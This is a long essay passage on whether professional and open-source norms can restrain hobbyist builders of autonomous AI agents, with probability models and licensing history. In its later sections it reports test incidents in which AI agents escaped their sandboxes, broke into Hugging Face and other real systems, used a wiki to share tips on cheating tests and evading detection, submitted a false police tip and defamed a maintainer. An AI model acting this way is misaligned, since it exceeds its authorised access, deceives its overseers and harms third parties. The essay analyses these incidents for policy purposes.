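Some advocates of full autonomy argue that it would help researchers understand human intelligence, that it would offset human error, or that artificial general intelligence would require it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control over such a system too.

A more practical objection is that the ban covers too much. An ordinary coding agent of 2026 writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours, and many professional programmers work with one all day. Such an agent is at or very near the highest level of the scale. An operator who wondered whether other builders follow the ban would conclude that almost nobody does, so in Bicchieri's terms it is a proposal and not yet a norm. It wasn't a norm inside Hugging Face either. Weeks before the paper appeared, the company released smolagents, a library for building agents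 that act by writing and running Python code, though by default it restricts what that code can import.

Whether an agent writes code is also not a very good measure of its danger. Ash, one of the agents in the Northeastern study, needed only an email account to send a defamatory warning to its mailing list. An agent that writes code on a machine with no network connection can do very little harm.

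Still, the point about guardrails has held up well. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that during security tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents turned a software repository tool into a message board and then used an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Nobody had given them a tool for either. I think the evidence supports a narrower rule than the paper's title, that an agent may write code only inside limits it can't change, and that a person must be able to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues close with similar proposals, including reliable override systems and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

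### The employer

When a manager or colleague finds that an engineer has broken the company's rules, the company can enforce the norm by taking away a project, a promotion or the job. Engineers can also put pressure on the company by refusing to do a piece of work, and if enough of them refuse together, the company has to change course or replace them. Both kinds of pressure depend on the engineer wanting to keep the job and on colleagues being able to see the work. Pressure from the company also depends on the company caring about the norm.

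Employee pressure had its best-known success at Google, over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from its Maven contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

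The employees had skills that were hard to replace, and most could easily have found other jobs. Bicchieri's account would also predict that the letter was useful, because anyone at Google with private doubts could see from the signatures how many colleagues expected the company, and by extension them, to stay out of this work.

The victory was limited, though. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, argued in the announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Protest had also become riskier for staff. In April 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing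 contract with the Israeli government.

None of these enforcement methods applies to a hobbyist builder. Nobody can take them off the project, and they aren't building it for an employer, so they can't threaten to resign. If they refuse to build something, their project stops, but somebody else can still build it. A day job gives an outsider some leverage over them, since an employer may dislike seeing its staff in the news, but only if the outsider knows who they are.

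### The licence

Licensing can enforce norms more strongly than dismissal can, because a dismissed engineer can work for a competitor. Where a profession is licensed, the law reserves certain work for people on a register. To join the register, candidates must pass exams and usually work under supervision. A board hears complaints against members and can strike them off, which bars them from doing the reserved work for anyone. The system depends on the law keeping unlicensed people out of that work.

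The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers developed it with two engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board, according to the society's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The exam had 81 candidates over its first five annual sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES, the council that sets such exams for engineers and surveyors, must review any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. It dropped the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

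IEEE-USA, the American arm of a large engineers' association, blames the low number of candidates partly on an entry requirement. Candidates first had to pass a general exam on the fundamentals of engineering, and many competent programmers had no training for it. Those who can pass it may still take the computer engineering exam, which covers some software. A simpler explanation is that people could write nearly any kind of software without a licence, so hardly anyone had a reason to sit the exam. This also means that a board can't do much to a programmer by taking away their licence.

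The computing profession has codes of conduct instead of licences. The best known belongs to the ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery), a professional society that can expel members but can't stop them from working. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes people's ethical decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

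All participants then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In one, they could copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. The code made no statistically significant difference to either the students' or the professionals' answers on any dilemma. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the page with the code did not change this result.

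One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. By the paper's counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software that evades a test, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Only 12 of the 63 students were willing. The professionals were paid survey panelists answering a questionnaire, so 40% isn't a reliable estimate of how many developers would really do it. But the results don't suggest that industry experience makes people more scrupulous.

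With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of perhaps 25 to 30 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company. Nobody faced any consequences, so the experiment tested the effect of reading a code, not of enforcing it. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical choices when there was a code, while others found no effect. In a 2018 NC State news release, Murphy-Hill called it admirable for the ACM to keep its code up to date and asked what else the profession could do.

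Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the paper knew that the ACM had a code, which may matter more for norms. In Bicchieri's account, a norm requires people to know a rule and expect others to follow it, and most of these developers could not have expected others to follow a code they didn't know existed. A hobbyist is even less likely to have come across the code, and has no membership to lose.

### The venue

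Researchers also depend on journals and conferences, because acceptance leads to invitations, citations and jobs. Some venues use this dependence to enforce norms of conduct as well as quality. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors about the wider effects of their work and letting reviewers refer papers for a separate ethics review. The threat of rejection works only on people who want what the venue offers.

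A 2021 case shows how much professionals can lose this way. It closely resembles the MJ Rathbun affair, which the agent's operator also called an experiment. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, deliberately flawed changes without permission, to see whether reviewers would catch them. When the developers objected, a senior maintainer banned the whole university from contributing. Within about a week, the researchers' department had halted the work, and the researchers had apologised and withdrawn a paper that a leading security conference had accepted.

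The conference and the university's ethics board did not spot the problem until outsiders complained. The board had decided that the study didn't count as research on human subjects. The conference and the university did give the researchers something to lose, whereas the operator of an anonymous agent has no paper to withdraw. A hobbyist publishes by uploading code without review, and the closest equivalent to acceptance is a rising number of stars from people who may never have run the program.

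### How well the routes hold professionals

Any comparison with hobbyists should recognize that professionals do not always behave well. In 2026, agents at two leading AI companies got out of control during tests, even though the staff they worked for had employers, colleagues, security teams and professional reputations.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their paper. According to Sabin's report, which is based on OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Around the end of May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27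 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these warning signs could have led to an earlier response.

Another group of OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits there. OpenAI did not disclose this until journalists reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, OpenAI enforced silence with the same power that lets an employer enforce a norm of openness.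 McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers similarly objected to their managers but didn't go to the authorities.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and said it would write a framework for reporting them. The defence is partly an excuse, but it accurately describes a missing norm. Wright (2026), in *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, contrasts this with aviation and nuclear energy, where set procedures govern an investigation. OpenAI chose what outside investigators could look at, and allowed the research group METR six days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms. That dependence makes it hard for them to punish a company.

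Anthropic's cases look less serious, but some also involved unauthorised access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that models including Mythos 5 got into real systems. In its later assessment, Anthropic stressed that the models had kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hidden what they did. It also found that Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real.

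In a separate incident on 18 July, the company had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of them was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). A hobbyist could easily make the same mistake of giving an agent a vague job on the live internet without checking what it would send to strangers.

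These incidents don't show that hobbyists are as careful as the laboratories. The laboratories were running more capable models, and in the hacking tests they had asked those models to attack things. They also keep records, so their accidents leave more evidence than a hobbyist's would. But people knew whom to hold responsible, which they would not with an anonymous operator. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, members of Congress wrote letters, and the company delayed a model while it reconsidered its safety practices. Employment did not prevent the harm, but it meant that an identifiable company with money had reasons to do better next time.

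### What still reaches an amateur

Amateurs have reputations too if they use a name, even a pseudonym. Someone who has contributed to open-source projects under the same handle for ten years would lose a good deal if other developers stopped trusting it. But a builder can easily abandon a handle made last week, and an agent's account can be just as new. So reputation most strongly restrains established builders, who probably need restraint least.

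The hope of a job gives employers some influence over people they haven't hired yet. OpenAI's hiring of OpenClaw's author will have encouraged other builders to think a popular agent could get them noticed. Builders who want such a job have a reason not to embarrass a future employer. But recruiters are far more likely to notice an agent that does something impressive than one that stops to ask permission, so the same hope can also push people to take risks.

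Conscience is the one restraint that fully applies to an anonymous builder, because it doesn't depend on anyone watching. The ACM experiment hints at what might prompt it. When asked whether they recognised any news stories in the dilemmas, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those 19 would have written the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow such stories may have been more scrupulous to begin with, and the researchers could not check the pattern among professionals because only one of them mentioned the scandal. Still, a story about a real person whom an agent defamed may influence a hobbyist more than a list of principles.

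Agents also make it easier for an operator to keep a clear conscience, because the operator can say, sometimes truthfully, that the agent did it. McNamara and colleagues cite an earlier study of employees who misused company computers, in which codes of conduct had little effect and a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

The esteem of peers is probably the most promising of these because it needs neither an employer nor a legal name, but it does need peers who can see what a builder does and who care. Bicchieri's conditions refer to the people whose expectations matter to the person deciding, and for a hobbyist those people are mostly other hobbyists. An AI researcher's disapproval may mean nothing to someone who has never wanted to publish a paper. An operator who posts about an agent that has run for a week without an approval prompt may be admired, or may be asked what the agent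 has access to, depending on how many readers already follow the rule themselves.

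## How many builders must comply for a norm to work

How many builders must comply depends on the harm the norm is meant to prevent. Suppose the esteem of peers led 999 of every 1,000 hobbyist builders to follow a rule for a whole year. That would prevent nearly all the damage if the rule were to read what an agent writes about named people before it goes out. It would not be enough for a rule against releasing a program that spreads between computers on its own, because one builder who broke it could do all the damage.

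### When one breach is enough

Call the number of builders n, and let p be the chance that any one of them breaks the rule during the year. Each builder then keeps it with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that two particular builders both keep it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n keep it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case somebody breaks it, so the chance of at least one breach is:

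```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each builder has a 999-in-1,000 chance of complying (p = 0.001), the chance P that at least one does not is about 9.5% with 100 builders, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 10,000. P rises even though builders in the larger groups are no more careless.

To keep P at 10% with 10,000 builders, p would have to be about 1 in 95,000. The real number of operators may be far higher. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying agents, repeats second-hand estimates of more than 500,000 running copies of OpenClaw in April 2026. If each copy had its own operator and every operator could do the harm, p would have to be roughly 1 in 4.7 million. It is hard to think of a voluntary norm that people follow that closely.

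A norm is more likely to work when few people are able to do the harm. With 100 builders, halving each one's probability of doing it (p) from 0.001 to 0.0005 cuts the probability that at least one does (P) from 9.5% to 4.9%.

### The most optimistic person decides

A builder who breaks the rule may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people, each of whom can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it would be good for everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and is as likely to be too high as too low.

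Say the true value is −1, so the step is a bad idea, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a probability p of about 16% of wrongly thinking the step a good idea. With only four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The group's average estimate would usually be about right, but the step is taken if even one person's estimate is above zero. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same and hadn't. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the laboratory creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was another case, since it happens if just one scientist in 100 decides to do it.

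Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- People can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each person can discount their own estimate. Anyone about to act alone should assume that theirs is the most optimistic estimate in the group, because only then does their choice make a difference. In one worked example, two people should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.
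- People can keep their own opinion but defer in what they do. They might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote and obey it. If no vote is possible, they might act only if they think a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though the paper concedes that it is unlikely to catch on.

Pooling evidence and holding a real vote require people to find each other, and no one has a list of everybody who runs an agent. Following existing customs works only where customs have formed. That leaves discounting and the imagined vote, which strangers can use. Discounting requires a guess at how many others could take the same step, and some statistics that, according to the paper, most people probably can't manage. The imagined vote is more practical. An operator can ask whether most people in their position would approve of an agent that publishes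 without review.

The answer depends on whom the operator imagines voting. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The people able to take a step also often liked the idea enough to learn how, so a vote among them leans towards going ahead. OpenClaw enthusiasts would probably have approved of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer, but a vote that included the maintainers who had to read its code might well have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues mention counting everyone affected, but don't settle on it.

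The best objection to all this comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that people who defied the majority have mostly done good, and names Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis among others. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, though they suspect that people remember the successes better. For agents, the objection is strong against a general rule such as "build nothing that most people would disapprove of", which might have stopped OpenClaw itself. It is much weaker against a rule about reading posts before they go out, because nobody expects skipping that step to lead to a breakthrough like Semmelweis's. The essay itself recommends arguing from specific harms.

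Institutions also catch many mistakes later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. Like the chemist's drug, a change proposed to an open-source project gets a later check, because a maintainer will look at it, but an agent that someone starts at home does not.

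### Harms that add up

With spam, harassment and leaked data, a second breach does as much harm as the first, so the expected number of breaches matters. That number is n × p, where n is the number of builders and p is each builder's chance of a breach. If 10,000 builders each have a 0.001 chance, the expected number is 10. Halving p halves the expected number of breaches for a group of any size, and it also halves the expected harm if the breaches are about equally bad.

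| Builders | Expected breaches, p = 0.001 | P | Expected breaches, p = 0.0005 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 99.3% |

In the bottom row, the norm results in five fewer victims a year, but P barely changes. Anyone who judged the norm only by whether any breach had happened would call it a failure.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a more general distinction between ways that individual contributions combine into a shared good. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells his main example, a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful owner determines how well everyone is protected. This is a weakest-link good, and so is safety from a harm that a single breach can cause. Other goods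 depend on the sum of what people do, as a clean mailbox depends on how much spam everybody sends. In a third type, best-shot goods, only the best single effort counts.

The same event can be a weakest-link problem for one side and a best-shot problem for the other. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models such a contest between a group of defenders and a group of attackers. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement, "We only have to be lucky once," made after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

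A norm needs very little compliance when it supplies a best-shot good, for which only the best single contribution matters. When Shambaugh wanted to know how MJ Rathbun had behaved, one reader with a good method for analysing GitHub records was enough. A norm that encourages people to publish such methods can succeed even if 9,999 builders out of 10,000 ignore it.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the three cases to computer security. If some people find it harder to be careful than others, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may be less careful than anyone already there. If everyone is alike, adding people makes no difference. Varian also finds that nobody in a weakest-link system has a reason to be more careful than the least careful member, so people tend to match each other. A norm could help by settling what level to match.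 But on the island, the careless owner's land floods too, whereas an anonymous operator whose agent defames a stranger loses little and so has less reason to match anybody.

Brooks objects that an owner on the island can build a wall around their own land and ignore the neighbours. This works, though on a square island with two owners, separate protection takes five side-lengths of wall, against four if they cooperate. Potential victims of agents can sometimes protect themselves in a similar way, as matplotlib did by requiring a human in the loop for new code. That rule kept the agent's code out of the project, but Shambaugh had no similar way to protect his reputation.

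### Where the known harms fall

Nearly all the harms home-built agents have caused so far are the kind that add up. Examples include MJ Rathbun's attack and an agent's blog posts complaining about its ban from Wikipedia. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes a smaller case from August, in which the agent reportedly removed somebody from a waiting list. Each incident hurt particular people, so preventing any one of them would have helped.

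Most of the failures in the Northeastern study are of this kind too. The leaked emails and bank details, and the defamatory warning to a mailing list, would have harmed the people they were about. The endless background programs, the disabled email server and the wrecked email set-up mainly harmed the operators, who have their own reasons to prevent a repeat. The corrupted "constitution" is a borderline case because one agent shared it with another unprompted, and if agents had kept sharing it, a single breach could have spread as Austin's rabbits did.

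ChaosGPT is the only attempt at a harm that a single builder could cause by breaking the norm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses it to illustrate that people might create dangerous AI on purpose. None of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse would have applied, because they assume good intentions.

The laboratories' accidents divide in the same way. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police did little harm alone, but the harm from false tips may grow faster than their number, since a thousand of them could bury the real ones. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was closer to the kind of harm that takes only one breach, because a secret needs to leak only once to damage the company.

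One-breach harms could still happen even though none has so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a discussion of how to release open-weight models, makes this point about catastrophic misuse. Even if such a disaster had a 50% chance of happening each year, there would be a 50% chance of getting through the first year without one.

### Buying time

A norm may delay the first breach even if it can't prevent one. Suppose breaches happen at random at a steady average rate of 10 a year, so the average wait for the first is about 5 weeks. If a norm halves the rate, the average wait doubles to about 10 weeks.

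Halving the rate of breaches doubles the average wait for one. If breaches would happen 10 times a year, this adds about five weeks. A software company might fix a known flaw in that time, but a parliament is unlikely to pass a law. If a breach would happen once a decade, halving the rate adds another ten years. The delay is therefore most useful where breaches were already rare.

A delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that spliced DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the pause held for the half a year or so they needed, until scientists at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

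Hobbyists who rely on open-weight models already wait longer for new capabilities, because those models are 6 to 12 months behind the best commercial ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Five more weeks is a modest addition to that delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a maker can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so the release is the deadline for any defenses that are meant to be in place first.

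### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula for P treats builders as independent, equally able and fixed in number, and none of this is quite true.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify that an AI system is safe, calls the same formula naive for a company's own AI systems. A developer who sees one try something dangerous and fail can tighten control of the rest, or switch them all off. Nobody can switch off all home-built agents, though a public scandal may make some operators more careful for a while.

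Hobbyists also share parts, so their breaches are correlated. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the most popular tenth of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, received 47% of downloads. A fault in one of these could make thousands of operators break a rule on the same day without knowing it. In an extreme case, 10,000 builders all copy one file, which has a 0.001 chance of being faulty. The expected number of breaches is still 10, because expected values add whether or not the builders are independent. But P, the chance of at least one breach, falls from 99.995% to 0.1%, and if the file is faulty, there are 10,000 breaches at once.

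Norms tie people together too. If builders keep a rule only because others do, p can jump for everyone in the same month.

The assumption that all builders are equally able to cause harm matters most for the worst harms. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the largest open-weight models take so much expertise to run and modify that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If only 100 of 10,000 builders could do some harm, P would be 9.5% at the original p, and a norm among those 100 would be worth having. The expertise barrier may be temporary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model much smaller than the largest ones, came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological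 knowledge.

Differences in builders' willingness to break a rule make a violation more likely. If 1,000 builders each have an independent 0.001 chance of breaking the rule, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If one builder is certain to break it and the other 999 never would, the average is the same but the chance of a violation is 100%. A norm that makes the 999 more careful would not change that. This is a serious problem for professional norms, because careful people are the most likely to adopt them.

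The number of builders doesn't stay fixed either. Xiong and Zhang count 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and 65,175 three months later. Skills aren't builders, but if the number of builders grew as fast, a norm that halved p in March would only have kept the expected number of breaches steady by June. Growth has since slowed, from about 350 new skills a day in the spring to about 130 a day between late June and mid-July. A norm can reduce breaches more easily when the community grows more slowly.

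Finally, an amateur's breach may add little to what companies already do or sell. Policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already cause. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the extra risk from open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear. Companies have also been accused of breaches. In *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, Arntz (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the state accuses the company of failing to contain experimental agents and misleading the public about its safety measures.

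Suppose laboratories and amateurs each caused 10 breaches a year, and only the first breach mattered. The average wait for it would be about 2.6 weeks. Halving the amateurs' rate would lengthen the wait to only about 3.5 weeks, and even eliminating their breaches would lengthen it to only about 5 weeks.

When harms add up, an amateur's breach of a norm matters just as much if a company has also breached it, because the amateur's victim is hurt no less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a large one. The best-known chatbots would also refuse to help with some of the harms amateurs cause, such as the attack on Shambaugh.

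## Rules that open-source projects make for themselves

Hobbyist builders mostly care what other builders think, and they meet many of them in open-source projects, which have plenty of rules. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, collected 109 documents from three large projects that make software for training AI models (PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle) and followed their rules through more than 1,700 saved changes. The rules fall under 17 themes, from how to submit code to how contributors move into roles with more authority. Rules about everyday work generally appeared first and changed most often, while rules about who holds which role came later and changed less. All three are mature projects with companies involved, whereas a weekend project may have no written rules.

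Open-source maintainers also have sanctions. They can close a person's pull request unread, take away the right to approve other people's changes, or ban someone from the project's chat. But nearly all of these sanctions concern how people behave inside the project. Open source's founding norm is that people may do what they like with the finished software.

### Freedom zero

The norm comes from the free-software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s after he found he couldn't repair a printer without its code. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users should have. The first, called freedom zero, is the freedom to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose". The others let users study and change the code, pass on copies, and pass on their own modified versions.

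The people who coined the term "open source" in 1998 dropped Stallman's politics and made the case to businesses instead, but they kept freedom zero. Under their Open Source Definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or stop anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind that definition, has since defined open-source AI too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AI definition as requiring that users be able to use the system for any purpose without needing permission.

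OpenClaw follows this tradition by using the MIT licence, whose one condition is that anyone who passes on the code must keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. OpenClaw's developers therefore could not have objected in court to anything MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, calls restrictions on use "a disastrous path" that would achieve little and could wreck the free-software community. David Gray Widder, a researcher who has studied open-source developers, explains the reasoning in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, opposes even a clause against torture because it thinks nobody could enforce one. If such clauses were enforceable, one developer might forbid use in war and another use in meat production. Anyone combining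 their code would have to obey both, and many users would turn to proprietary software instead.

The argument about conflicting clauses is the stronger one. An ordinary program may use hundreds of packages by different people, and it would be unusable if a few dozen of those packages each came with its own moral rules. The enforcement argument is weaker because even partial compliance is worthwhile when harms add up.

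### Leaving with the code

Anyone who may copy and change a project's code can also start a separate version, called a fork, which limits what any maintainer can impose. In late 2014, leading contributors to Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, started a fork called io.js because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent managed the project. The two merged the next year under a foundation. In August 2023, the company HashiCorp changed the licence of its tool Terraform to keep competitors from building products on it. By late September, a fork called OpenTofu had the backing of the Linux Foundation.

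After a fork, the original maintainers still have the project's name, its official download page and the habits of most users. Someone also has to find and fix security holes in the new copy, and most users would rather stay where that already happens. Maintainers can therefore impose a rule that users find mildly annoying, but a rule that many users hate may lead to a fork that drops it. The fork may also lack the original project's other rules, which is a reason for maintainers to be selective about the rules they insist on.

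An operator who dislikes a rule built into an agent framework can delete that line from their own copy without starting a rival project. Keeping a private copy up to date is getting easier now that a coding agent can do much of the work.

### The deepfake makers

In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied what a project does when its leaders object to some of its users. The project makes free software for deepfakes, videos that swap one person's face for another's. A 2019 count found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent, nearly all of it depicting women celebrities. The project's leaders condemned such pornography in a prominent public statement. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they interviewed eleven of its developers, moderators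 and users.

The leaders gave several reasons for not building restrictions into the software. The first was the licence. They had released the code under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms, and they believed this left them unable to impose restrictions. "There is no takesies-backsies," one contributor said. They were partly right, because changing the terms would have required consent from many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But one of the leaders who complained of having no control had helped choose the licence. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project".

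The licence did not prevent leaders from adding technical restrictions, and they had discussed a filter that would reject pornographic images and a watermark that would identify the result as a deepfake. Many participants saw no point in such features because anyone could remove them. One leader feared that if he built in filters, users would move to a fork that had neither the filters nor the project's ethical guidelines and moderators. Some also found the idea of policing other people's computers distasteful. One pointed out that rival services could filter images because they processed them on their own servers.

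Others argued that deepfakes were coming anyway ("this genie's out of the bottle"). One leader, when asked how likely it was that someone had used the software to try to influence an election, replied that without it they would have used another app. Some called the software just a tool and compared themselves to paint manufacturers, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture.

These arguments treat any restriction that can be removed as useless. But one participant pointed out that people who want to make abusive videos usually care about the result and not about how the software works, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Widder and colleagues agree that a tool's design makes some uses more likely and others less likely.

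The leaders sanctioned users instead of restricting the code. They refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for such help. In the chat room, where more than 500 users were often online at once, even discussing pornography led to an immediate ban. Help was valuable because the software took a lot of manual work to set up and use.

It is hard to know what this achieved. The users interviewed thought the leaders were doing about all they could, and the rule made clear to newcomers what the project disapproved of. But the study did not measure whether anyone made fewer abusive videos, and one leader admitted that people with such plans "are not going to tell us". Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from automatic crash reports, but ignored those uses because the reports helped him improve the software. Members did not entirely agree on the norm,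 and some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

The rules came partly from conscience and partly from outside pressure. One leader remembered that they "just all happened to be in the same place" on the question. Another said the public statements were a response to Google dropping the project from its search results and GitHub putting the project's page behind a login. He removed pornographic images from old discussions on GitHub and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition of removing the login. The leaders felt unfairly treated, because a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently faced no such penalties.

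Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how software is built from those that come from how people use it. Open source deals well with the first kind because anyone can read the code, find the fault and see who wrote it, but it has no equivalent for the second, since nobody publishes what they do with the program. The same is true of home-built agents. If an update to OpenClaw exposed operators' passwords, strangers could find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. But MJ Rathbun's personality file was on its operator's own machine, and nobody else read it until the operator chose to publish it.

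Eleven interviews in one project can't show how open-source developers in general behave. All the participants were men, the leaders helped write the recruitment message, and people describing their own ethics to a researcher may flatter themselves. The study is also too pessimistic a guide to agents. An agent can harm a stranger even when its operator means no harm, and such an operator has little reason to evade a project's rules, unlike someone who sets out to make an abusive deepfake. But refusing support has become a weaker sanction since 2022, because an operator banned from a project's chat can now ask a language model for help with the set-up and may well get a better answer.

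### Ethics in the licence

Some developers have tried to write their objections into the licence, so that violators could be sued. The best-known early attempt failed within days. In August 2018, Jamie Kyle, a maintainer of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript code, added a clause to its licence. The clause barred a list of organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, from using Lerna because they worked with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. After an outcry, another maintainer restored the old licence and removed Kyle from the project, citing breaches of its code of conduct.

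The following year, the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, named after the doctors' oath, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative replied that software under such a licence was not open source, and few projects adopted it. Tens of thousands of projects, including Linux, have adopted Ehmke's earlier Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for project members. Developers accept rules about how members treat each other much more readily than rules about what users may do.

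In the Stack Overflow article, Widder reports Ehmke telling him that misuse by companies is the more pressing concern, and that companies' lawyers "care very much about what a license says". She does not measure success by the number of projects that adopt a licence. Her argument is a good reply to the objection that ethical licences are unenforceable, but it is not much help with hobbyist builders, because she concedes that anonymous users may not care.

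AI developers have had more success with the idea, at least on paper. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences that let anyone use a model for any purpose except those listed. These became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. They rely on ordinary contract and copyright law. The owner permits use on conditions and can sue a user who breaks them for breach of contract or copyright infringement. To do so, the owner has to find out about the breach, identify the person responsible and be willing to go to court.

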